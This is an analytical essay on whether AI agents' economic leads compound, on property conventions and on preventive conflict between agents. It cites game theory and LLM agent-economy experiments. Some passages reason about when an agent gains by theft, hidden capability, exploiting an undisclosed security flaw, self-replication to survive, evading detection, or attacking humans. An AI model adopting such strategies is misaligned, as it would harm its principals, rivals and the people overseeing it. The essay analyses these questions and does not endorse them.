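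In Fearon's account, the declining side fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. He stresses that it can have this motive without fearing a later attack.

Here a leader attacks a rising rival, so the argument does not always favour the poor. But if the leader is pulling ahead, its rivals are the ones in decline, and they have reason to attack before it is too late. The faster the lead compounds, the stronger that reason becomes. In the earlier example with *r* at 2, the gap grew from 1.3-fold to 16-fold in 39 months, and a rival that foresaw such growth would have little to gain by waiting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

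A fast-growing agent might avoid an attack by giving up some of its strength. Fearon points out that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) gives demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes as examples of such concessions. He finds that when both sides know each other's strength, shifts in power do not lead to war as long as they can bargain over the sources of that power. An AI agent could give a rival a copy of its software at almost no expense, but it might lose most of its lead.

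Conceding computing power to a rival also makes the rival stronger and able to demand more next time. Powell's analysis suggests that this need not end in a fight if each concession shifts power only a little. The rival then gains ground gradually, and no single concession is worth fighting over. A concession that shifts power a great deal can lead to a fight. If fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake, a fight is certain only when the concession would raise the rival's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points. A month of rented computing would rarely do that, but administrator access to the leader's data centres might.

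A large advantage from striking first can also make bargains impossible to keep. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, and the threat of revenge doesn't help because the victim would be dead. In Powell's version, if fighting destroys 10% of what is at stake and both sides are patient, no bargain is safe when attacking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, there is less room for agreement, but in Fearon's analysis the gunslingers' problem arises only when attacking improves the odds of winning.

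Fearon doubts that many wars between states start this way, since states have usually lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages make other disputes harder to settle. AI agents could be more like the gunslingers if one agent could lock another out of all its accounts within seconds.

Powell also describes a reason to attack that requires no shift in power. Trying to remove a threat may take fewer resources than deterring it forever. An agent that earns 1 unit a year and uses 0.2 of it for defence keeps 8 units over ten years. If an attack destroys 10% of the income but has a 90% chance of ending the threat permanently, the agent keeps 9 units if it succeeds. Assuming it keeps nothing if it fails, the attack is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 units on average.

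### Hidden strength

Even when a bargain would hold, the two sides may fail to reach it because they disagree about who would win a war. Fearon recounts that on the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise but could not convince Russia of its strength. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims alone, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

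An agent that has found an unknown flaw in a leader's security is in a similar position. It could demand payment for leaving the leader alone, but proving that the flaw exists would let the leader repair it, so using the flaw may be more profitable than bargaining over it.

Secrecy also matters for preventive attacks. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro found that the threat of attack deters a military build-up if everyone can see it before it takes effect. Power then doesn't shift, so there is nothing to prevent by fighting. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building.

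This partly answers the worry that a leader whose advantage compounds will provoke its rivals. If rivals can watch the leader's progress and credibly threaten to attack, the leader may choose to slow down. But research on a private computer cluster is probably easier to hide than an army, and a leader that expects an attack has a strong reason to hide it. Its rivals would then have to choose between attacking on suspicion and waiting until the leader was too strong to attack.

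### Copies, courts and growth

All these models come from the study of conflicts over things like land and income, which two sides cannot both have. Software is different because a rival can copy the leader's weights and end its lead without making it poorer.

Copies also make an agent harder to destroy. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, argues that AI systems would have reason to replicate themselves and scatter the copies, because losing any one of them would then matter less. This weakens the case for a preventive attack. In the ten-year example, if whichever agent loses the fight restores itself from a backup after three years and the two then bargain on the later terms, attacking is worth 3 × 0.63 + 7 × 0.46 = 5.11 units to the leader, slightly less than the 5.14 it could get by bargaining. Attacking would be better only if the loser took at least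 four years to recover. But a backup restores only the agent's software, so recovery may take much longer if the winner has also taken the loser's chips and money.

Outside enforcers can also weaken the paradox of power. In Hirshleifer's model, everything the two sides produce goes into a pool that they fight over, whereas banks, courts and cloud providers protect much of what people own. Suppose they secure 80% of each side's output for its producer, and only the other 20% goes into the pool. With starting resources of 140 and 60 and $m$ at 1, each side would spend only 10 units on fighting instead of 50. The richer side would end up with 122 units and the poorer one with 58, so the richer side's share would fall only from 70% to 68%. Even quite imperfect enforcement can therefore protect a leader from most of this effect, though it would do much less for an agent without a principal.

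Hirshleifer's model has no growth during the contest, and the ten-year example takes the rival's growth as given, but a leader may try to limit that growth. Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that a powerful state that fears a weaker one's growth may restrict the weaker state's access to resources or trade. If the restrictions are severe enough, the weaker state may go to war even though fighting is costly. A leading AI agent that controlled most of the supply of new chips could similarly refuse to sell them to its rivals. The rivals would keep everything they already held, so this would not be expropriation, but it could give them a reason to attack the leader.

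In the models, each side's goals are also fixed. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that a criminal AI system might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid imprisonment. A rising agent could in principle similarly rewrite its goals so that it would keep a bargain even after it became the stronger side. This would solve the commitment problem, but only if its rival could verify the change and be confident that it was permanent.

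## The view that agents will respect each other's property

An agent can keep a bargain without rewriting its goals if keeping it already serves them. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), saying that people should worry less about whether future robots share human values than about whether robots and people share a law. He compared the problem to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly wants good company, low prices and little danger of robbery, so how the locals answer surveys about their values hardly matters. Hanson thought everyone would be in the retiree's position once robots were far more capable than people, and he expected people to live well if the robots kept the peace with them by the same law that they used among themselves.

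Hanson's hope for people therefore depends on his claim that robots with different goals will need a law to protect them from one another. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers, he extended the idea to successive generations. He thought it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which the old pay the young for specific loyalties than to try to prove that no later AI will ever acquire unwelcome values.

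In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which argues for AI legal rights, Matthew Barnett considers an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. He argues that if it is about as capable as a person, theft and fraud are poor strategies, because someone might lock it up or switch it off, which would stop it producing anything. If it can own property, it can work and buy paperclips with its wages. Barnett excepts AIs that value stealing for its own sake, but he thinks few would. The same reasoning applies whether the potential victim is a person or another AI.

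### The fear of being next

In Barnett's argument, AIs respect property because someone might punish them for stealing. Assadi argues that they would have reason to respect it even if nobody could punish them. If a coalition of AIs robbed humans, each member would learn that robbery was now normal and that it might be the next victim. Even a member that escaped robbery would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

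Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because a total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere.

Alaska is an easy case, though, because seizing its wealth would give other Americans only about $3,000 each, which is little compared with the harm of a constitutional collapse. A single agent that could empty a rival's accounts wouldn't have to share what it took, so it could have a stronger incentive to expropriate.

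In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview, Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, to illustrate the damage that expropriation does. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and abolished private trade. Assadi says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Lenin retreated from the policy within a few years. But Russia was also fighting a civil war just after a world war, so these figures can't show how much of the collapse came from the takings. The Bolsheviks also took from nearly everyone at once. Economies survive a good deal of ordinary crime, and if one agent robs another, the rest may treat it as such.

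Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that people keep to because each expects the others to. He does not think it depends on human instinct, and as evidence he cites hunter-gatherers, many of whom require successful hunters to share their kill. A skilled hunter who refuses faces ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. This evidence helps his case, since AI agents without human instincts could still adopt property. But it also weakens his case by showing that a group can live for a very long time by a convention that makes its most successful member hand over the surplus. Agents might also settle on a rule that protects only the strong.

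### Property without a state

The hawk–dove game, which John Maynard Smith and others developed to explain animal contests, is a biological model of how such conventions begin. In the game, two animals want the same thing. A "hawk" always fights for it, and a "dove" gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. A "bourgeois" animal fights if it got there first and yields if it is the intruder.

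*Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* (Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti, 2021) uses a version of the game in which the prize is worth 50, the loser of a fight suffers damage of 100, and two doves that share waste 10 each. The table uses these numbers to show what each type earns on average against bourgeois opponents when it is owner and intruder equally often, and adds a case in which the prize is four times as large.

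| Strategy against bourgeois opponents | Prize of 50 | Prize of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 25 | 100 |
| Hawk | 12.5 | 125 |
| Dove | 7.5 | 45 |

With the smaller prize, a hawk does worse than the animals around it, because it keeps what it owns but also fights other owners, losing 25 on average in each of those fights. Respect for possession therefore sustains itself without police or courts. With the larger prize, the hawk gains on average even from fighting, so it does better than the others and the convention fails. The outcome changes at the point where the prize equals the damage that a loser suffers.

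The opposite rule, under which owners yield to intruders, would be just as stable in the basic model, but animals hardly ever follow it. Fabbri and colleagues cite a review of 100 papers that found 84 species in which owners fight and intruders yield, and one species that does the opposite. In their laboratory experiment, people never settled on the opposite rule. Intruders yielded to owners most consistently when the owner had earned possession by winning a treasure hunt or a tedious task, instead of receiving it as a gift.

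Possession is less clear for digital things. If two agents hold the same file of model weights, both possess it, and a rule that intruders must yield doesn't determine which of them is the intruder. The biologist Alan Grafen noticed another weakness, that agents who consistently lose under a convention have no reason to keep to it. He called this the "desperado effect". Anyone can launch a new agent with an empty wallet, so an AI economy could have many agents in this position.

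Experiments show that property can emerge among people who can steal freely, though not reliably. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, let participants specialise, trade and steal from one another without penalty. Property emerged where participants chose to form groups, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded the others that everyone would benefit if theft stopped, and then acted accordingly. Results got worse on average when the experimenters also offered optional private protection.

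In a related study, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, Kimbrough compared people with simple software agents that reciprocated and made small adjustments to improve their earnings. In five of six sessions, the people invented "mutual taking", in which they traded by agreeing to take each other's goods, using an ability meant for theft. The software agents did not invent mutual taking, but they adopted it once Kimbrough made it available to them. They were far simpler than the language models behind agents in 2026, so the result is little evidence of what those models would invent. It does suggest that agents can keep a convention they would not have found unaided.

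In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) ran an experiment in which participants had good and bad spells at different times. Many at first tried to take from others, who could resist at a loss to both sides, but later took turns giving. Early thefts among AI agents therefore would not prove that theft will last, though they might still do lasting harm. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson found in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange* that groups with a history of unenforced property rights were later worse at building long-distance trade.

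The security of property also depends on how the resource is distributed. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, DeScioli and Wilson had people steer avatars that foraged and fought for virtual food worth real money. The avatar that arrived first usually won when the food lay in patches. When the food was spread evenly, costly fights were rare and no first-arrival rule appeared.

*Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement* (Kimbrough, 2011) describes how miners in the California Gold Rush squatted on federal land in relative peace with no legal authority. They wrote their own codes, which let a newcomer take over another miner's claim under set conditions. A few plots were rich and most were worthless, so every miner wanted the freedom to keep searching. In Kimbrough's computer simulation, property was less secure when the resource was unevenly spread, and much less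 secure when it was scarce. Kimbrough also cites a survey which found that animals defend territory most when resources are moderately abundant and moderately uneven. This may reconcile the simulation with the foraging experiment. Advanced chips are scarce and a few agents may control most of them, so they resemble the resources that were less secure in the simulation.

### When respect pays

Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from a calculation that leaves out how everyone behaves after a theft. Under this calculation, a strong party would seem to gain by taking a weaker party's property whenever it is worth more, after subtracting the resources spent stealing it, than anything the weaker party could produce with it. Grace has since partly changed her mind about whether law could protect people from such a strong party.

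Suppose an agent earns $v$ in each period while agents respect property and $c$ in each period once they stop. Let $d$ now stand for the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. A theft brings loot worth $L$ after expenses, and the peace ends from the next period on. The thief then loses $v - c$ in every later period. From today's point of view, these losses are worth $d(v-c)$, then $d^2(v-c)$, and so on, which adds up to $d(v-c)/(1-d)$. The agent therefore does at least as well by respecting property as long as

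$$L \le \frac{d(v-c)}{1-d}$$

If $v$ is 10, $c$ is 4 and $d$ is 0.9, the limit is 54. If $d$ is only 0.5, it is 6.

The right-hand side depends on what the potential thief stands to lose, not on what the victim owns. At the higher limit, a leader is safe if a rival could take 40 units from it, but not if the rival could take 100. If that theft ends the peace, every agent becomes open to theft, including those whose 5 units were too few to be worth breaking the peace for. If a leader's exposed holdings start at 20 units and grow by 30% a year while its rivals' earnings stay flat, those holdings pass the limit within four years.

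The leader can deter theft by dividing its holdings among vaults of 50 units, if a thief can open only one of them. It can also pay its rivals to keep the peace. A payment of 3 units per period raises a rival's peacetime income from 10 to 13 and the limit from 54 to 81, which is enough to cover 80 exposed units. Kimbrough cites a model by the economist Abhinay Muthoo in which such transfers make property secure under a wider range of conditions. If incomes in both peace and conflict instead grow by 5% per period, the limit rises from 54 to 103, because a rival that steals gives up more future income.

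Time horizons may be a problem for AI agents, since AI companies routinely retire old models. An agent that would otherwise weight the next period at 0.9, but has only an even chance of still running by then, effectively has a $d$ of 0.45 and a limit of about 5. If it knows exactly when it will stop, theft in the last period has no consequences for it. Its rivals can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain from restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An agent that works for the long-term good of its principal would have a longer horizon than its own expected life, but one with private goals would not.

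The formula also assumes that others notice the theft. If they trace only a quarter of thefts, the limit falls from 54 to 13.5. A commenter on Barnett's essay argued that, whatever the law forbids, a capable AI that would gain by breaking it will look for ways to do so unseen, and may accept even a 40% chance of getting caught. Barnett had replied to an earlier version of the objection by citing Fearon's argument that rational parties can usually find a bargain better than fighting. The commenter answered that such a bargain would be extortion. The AI would demand payment for not doing harm, and it or another AI could make the same demand five minutes later, so paying would not keep an agent's holdings safe.

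Perhaps the weakest assumption is that one theft ends the peace with everybody. If a thief has 20 equally valuable trading partners and only the victim stops dealing with it, it loses 0.3 units per period instead of 6, and the limit drops from 54 to 2.7. The limit returns to 54 only if the other 19 also act against a thief that did nothing to them. In Kimbrough's simulation, agents rarely stepped in to defend someone else's claim, whatever the resource was like. Assadi's argument does not require them to, since everyone who hears of the theft may invest less for fear of being next. But investing less also hurts the thief's honest partners, so they have a reason to convince themselves that the victim was a special case.

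### Contracts between enemies

Salib and Goldstein use a similar calculation to argue that legal rights could keep the peace between humans and AIs. They treat each side as one player that can either leave the other alone or attack, meaning try to disable it for good. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, because 5,000 beats 3,000 and 1,000 beats nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack although both would do better at peace.

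Giving AIs a simple right not to be switched off by humans would not reliably solve this. Whatever AIs gained from the right, humans would lose, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it once that became profitable. Contracts are different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein imagine a sale that raises each party's payoff from 1 to 3. Without enforcement, a buyer who takes the goods and refuses to pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing, so they don't trade. If a court makes the buyer pay damages, the buyer gets only 2 by cheating, and both do better by keeping the deal.

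To make contracts worth having, AIs would also need property rights and the right to sue for deliberate damage. Someone could otherwise confiscate whatever they earned, and a human could start negotiations by threatening to delete them if they had no right to sue.

With all three rights, either side can still attack and take 5,000, but this ends the trade. Trading brings each side 3 per round, so after 1,667 rounds each has gained 5,001, more than it would have taken by attacking. Mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects an attack would rather strike than wait. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a "stag hunt", in which each side wants to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early, while AIs are still weak, to signal that humans intend to keep the peace.

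The figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out discounting, which can make any number of rounds insufficient, though Salib and Goldstein say it would in general only increase the number required. If each round counts for 0.999 of the one before, trade that goes on forever is worth 3,000, which is not enough. For the argument to work, the weight has to be above 0.9994. An agent that makes one such trade a day then has to value a payoff a year away at more than 80% of its present worth, which is a reasonable degree of patience, but an agent that makes one a month has to value it at more than 99%. The argument therefore suits agents that trade constantly better than occasional partners.

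One part of Salib and Goldstein's argument works better between rival AIs than between humans and AIs. Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because there might be nobody left to bring a suit and no court left to hear it. If one trading agent cripples another, the courts remain and the victim's principal can sue. Principals already have the legal rights that Salib and Goldstein want for AIs, but an agent without a principal lacks them.

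Other parts of the argument apply less well to competing AI agents. With only two players, an attack ends all trade, but an agent that destroys one of 20 rivals can still trade with the other 19. Salib and Goldstein also rely on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving the less valuable tasks to others. For example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do a tax return that would take the lawyer half an hour. Similarly, an AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't run on chips. Salib and Goldstein warn that this fails if the worker uses up the resource the employer is short of, as a rival AI does with chips.

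Suppose agent A produces 10 units of value with an hour of computing and agent B produces 4. A has no use for B's labour but wants B's chips. If A rents them for 7 units an hour, each agent is 3 units better off than before. B would then live off its property, much like the humans in Assadi's account, and A could save the 7 units by seizing the chips. Whether A refrains depends on what it would lose in its dealings with other agents. Theft would be foolish if A also rents from ten other owners who would all cut it off, but their refusal would hardly matter if A already owns most of what it needs.

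### Agents with little to lose

Differences in strength give each agent its own limit. With $v$ still at 10 and $d$ at 0.9, a strong agent that would earn 9 per period in open conflict will break the peace for anything above 9 units, while a weak agent that would earn only 1 will do so only for more than 81. The convention thus restrains the weak much more than the strong, and the poor may be in more danger from the rich than the rich are from the poor. But an agent so poor that it earns 2 in peace and 1 in conflict also has a limit of 9, so the threats come both from agents that can do without the peace and from those that get almost nothing out of it.

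Many agents of similar strength would be safer, as long as they do not act as one. Assadi points out that property exists to solve coordination problems, so AIs that coordinated perfectly would have no need to preserve it, but he doubts that they will coordinate that well. An agent can't prove its intentions by sharing its source code if it runs on a neural network that even the agent itself can't read. Rivals could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it. The same distrust that makes peace treaties hard to believe also makes it hard for agents to band together to rob others, because they would have to trust one another with the loot.

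In the extreme case, an agent earns as much in conflict as in peace. Its limit is zero, so it will take anything worth more than the expense of taking it. Salib and Goldstein think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. It would have to win easily, need nothing from its victims afterwards, and act too fast for them to destroy what it wanted to take. An agent that can destroy its own chips before an attacker reaches them can make itself a poor target even for a much stronger rival.

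## Does a lead grow or fade when nobody steals?

An agent that nobody robs can still fall behind, because its holdings lose value while its rivals improve. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as the company's P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If the world's whole stock grows at that rate, an agent that controls 20% of it and stops buying will control 8% after one year and about 3% after two, even if all its chips still work.

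The agent needs a steady income to keep its share. Income from doing something its rivals can't do may not last long.

### Ability gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

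The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology drive the price down. If an agent is the first to offer a service, sells the same amount every quarter and has to cut its price by 66% each time, it earns two-thirds of its first year's revenue in the first three months.

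Benchmark prices probably exaggerate this squeeze. One commenter on the article pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and often a person's sign-off, and their prices may fall much more slowly. Another noted that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the price decline.

Leaders also benefit when ability gets cheaper. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the risk of their taking the leaders' customers is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

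When agents rent their models, an agent that is ahead only because it runs on a better model loses that lead once its rivals can rent an equally good one. But cheap models don't make agents more equal in wealth, because a richer agent can rent the new model too, and can rent more of it.

The same is true when new models displace old ones. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a model with a five-point lead would lose it in about four months if it didn't improve. But a principal can move its agent to the newer model without changing the agent's account, goal or customers. So the same few accounts may stay the richest even if the leading model changes several times a year.

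### How far behind imitators stay

AI developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the figure at 16- to 60-fold for developers matching a level that others have already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objected that the higher figures depend mainly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their makers had used unusually large amounts of computing to compensate for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them looked like huge improvements.

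The table shows how long a follower would take to reach the leader's current level at each of these rates if it learned every new method immediately and neither side's computing power changed.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Follower has half the leader's computing | Follower has a tenth | Follower has a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months | 20 months |
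| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

By the time the follower reaches the leader's current level, the leader has advanced by the same number of months. Imitation therefore limits the size of a lead but does not remove it. To overtake the leader, the follower needs more computing power or a method that the leader lacks.

Better methods may make up for a lot of missing hardware. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than additional computing to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than outsiders had typically estimated. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, concludes that computer clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough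 to train dangerous models. A reply points out that this describes most of the models, not all of them, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. Kaplan still thinks computing may be the most important resource for AI research, so the developer with the most chips may also discover the most methods.

Developers also try to stop their methods from spreading. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

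Even a method that everyone knows may help the leader most. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If two developers training at those scales both adopted it, the larger one's 100,000-fold computing advantage would become equivalent to about 364,000-fold. Still, a follower can do well with limited hardware. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was near the frontier at the time, in under 2.8 million chip-hours, although export controls limited its access to the best chips.

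Close imitation has so far not made incomes equal. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some of these firms give away the weights of strong models, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the figure suggests that a rival can be only months behind in ability but far behind in income.

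### When the winner takes the losers' stakes

Leads grow in some experiments with AI agents but not in others, and differences in the experiments' rules explain much of this. The most extreme result comes from a betting market in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), where three agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, bet repeatedly on a hidden outcome. All bets went into one pool, and the agents that had bet on the right outcome split it in proportion to their stakes. Each agent got a report of the same coin flip, which was one part of the outcome. One agent's report was always right, another's was wrong 10% of the time and the third's was wrong 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the agent whose report was always right had at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

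Simple arithmetic gives roughly this result. Suppose the agent whose reports are wrong 10% of the time puts 90% of its money on the reported side of the coin and 10% on the other. When the report is right, its wealth falls by 10% relative to the perfectly informed agent, which put everything on the right side. When the report is wrong, it falls by 90%. After nine correct reports and one wrong one, the ratio of its wealth to the leader's is $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, or 3.9%, of what it was at the start. At this rate, the leader is about 440,000 times as rich after 40 rounds.

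The general rule, which Qian tested in a separate experiment, is

$$G_a - G_b = I_a - I_b$$

where $G$ is the average growth of an agent's wealth per round on a logarithmic scale, and $I$ is the amount of information in its signal. The perfect report has an $I$ of 0.693 and the one with 10% errors has an $I$ of 0.368. When Qian calculated both sides of the equation from the probabilities that agents stated, they never differed by more than 0.046.

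Luck mattered too. In a second market, two of the three agents had identical information and should have ended up equally rich. They did in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. Qian thinks this is because one of the pair sometimes staked everything on an outcome that didn't occur, while the other bet differently. An agent with no money can't bet again, so it couldn't recover from such a loss. The yard-sale model works similarly, but it limits how much a trader can lose at once.

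Nothing in the market could make a lead fade. No agent could buy a better signal, and no new agent could enter with fresh money. Each round had a new coin flip, so badly informed agents could not benefit from copying the previous round's odds. In a financial market, a well-informed trader's orders move prices and reveal some of what it knows. An agent should therefore gain much less than Qian's winner did if its data are only slightly better and rivals can imitate it.

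Competition was much gentler in *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), where losing meant missing a sale. Twenty language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, ran shops, each starting with 22,500 units of money. In each of six steps, the agents bid against one another for limited stock, then set prices and wrote an advertising slogan. Each simulated buyer saw only some of the shops, was more likely to see those whose slogans suited it, and bought from the cheapest it saw.

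On average across ten runs, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.21 over the six steps, and the four largest agents' share rose from 23% to 33%. The two best earners, both versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, made just over half of all profits. Agents that won stock early had more money for later auctions, while those that failed to win any had nothing to sell. By the end, only about 40% of the agents were still active.

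However, models that failed rarely went bankrupt. One never managed to submit a valid bid and ended with the 22,500 units it had started with, whereas in the betting market that money would have been at stake in every round. Price competition also limited the winners' gains, and profit margins shrank over time.

Zheng and colleagues describe rank mobility as high, without giving a figure, but also describe a small group that built up capital early and stayed ahead. Both can be true, because 14 of the 20 agents ended, on average, within about 15% of where they started, so a single good sale could move one of them several places. Turnover among the top agents would be more informative, but six steps may be too few to measure it.

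### When agents do not spend

In a third experiment, agents could keep their money, and their ranking by wealth hardly changed at first. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, placed 100 agents in a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. The agents earned wages, ran businesses and could set prices. They began with very unequal wealth, so the experiment shows what happened to an existing lead.

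| Simulated time | Runs | Correlation between starting and final wealth ranks | Agents that changed wealth fifth | Final Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 |

If wealth had no effect on later rank, about 80% of agents would have moved to a different fifth of the ranking. A study that stopped after two weeks, as many do, would have found that the ranking barely changed. The longer runs had more mobility and slightly less inequality. The richest tenth's share was 58% in the two-week runs and 51% in the 26-week run. Only one run lasted 26 weeks, but all four 12-week runs had more mobility than any of the two-week runs.

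The rich agents kept most of their lead but didn't extend it, because little money changed hands. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, the recipients still had 96.7% of the money, whereas people typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. When agents don't spend, others have little chance to earn, and agents can't extend a lead without investing. The town is therefore a poor test of the compounding view, which assumes that leaders reinvest.

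Owners were passive as well. When tourists arrived at 12 times the lowest rate, business revenue rose 4.6-fold but wages rose by only 3%, and the owners almost never changed a price. The extra money stayed in the businesses, so the Gini coefficient for the agents barely changed. A measure of agents' personal balances can therefore leave out wealth that builds up in the firms they control.

The results also depended on the model. When Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, the Gini coefficient rose by 6% and the number of agents that moved to a different fifth rose by 62%. But gpt-oss-20b failed at about twice as many economic actions, so some of the extra movement may have come from mistakes. A model trained to seek profit might spend and invest much more than either of these.

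### Taxes, refunds and early positions

Redistribution could in principle keep a lead from growing, and one live platform has tried it. AITRAP, a public arena launched in October 2026, has 22 agents that write pieces of reasoning other agents can extend. The agents earn credits for their contributions and pay tax on each day's earnings, at 25% on the first 200 credits, 50% on the next 200 and 75% on the rest. An agent that earns 318 credits in a day pays 109.

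*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of about 0.58 for agents' activity scores over the economy's first nine days. The plausible range was wide, from 0.41 to 0.72, because there were so few agents. The coefficient doesn't measure credits, so it cannot show how equally wealth was distributed among the agents after the tax.

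The share of activity belonging to the top four agents fell from 97% to 49% within six days. The platform had just lowered its top tax rate from 98% to 75%, raised the rewards for some less common kinds of contribution, and changed how certain agents chose what to do. These changes came too close together to separate their effects, so the drop is not good evidence that the tax worked. The top ten agents still had 92–93% of all activity afterwards, so activity mostly spread within the upper half.

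The tax is also weaker than its rates suggest, because an author gets back 90% of the tax on a contribution the first time another agent extends it. An author who paid 75 credits gets 67 back, so agents whose work others extend pay little overall.

Early or well-placed contributions could keep bringing in activity long after an agent wrote them. One agent scored 7,782 from only eight contributions, while another wrote 3,533 and scored 178. Lei and Lei suggest that the tax falls on agents writing new contributions but barely reduces the returns to agents whose old contributions others build on. This might explain why the top four lost share to the agents just below them but the rest did not catch up.

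The study's first author created the platform, which is a serious conflict of interest. Much of the data also came from live pages that nobody archived. The study does show why published rules are an unreliable guide to redistribution. In late November, the system was crediting 100 for every type of contribution, while its rules page still listed a different amount for each.

### Reinvestment over years

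None of these four experiments let an agent spend its profits on a better model than its rivals had, on chips or on research, so they left out the strongest reason to expect leads to grow. They also kept the same participants throughout, so no newcomer with a better model or fresh money could overtake the leader. The longest run covered half a simulated year. An experiment that allowed both upgrades and new entrants would be a much better test of whether leads compound, especially if it ran through several generations of models.

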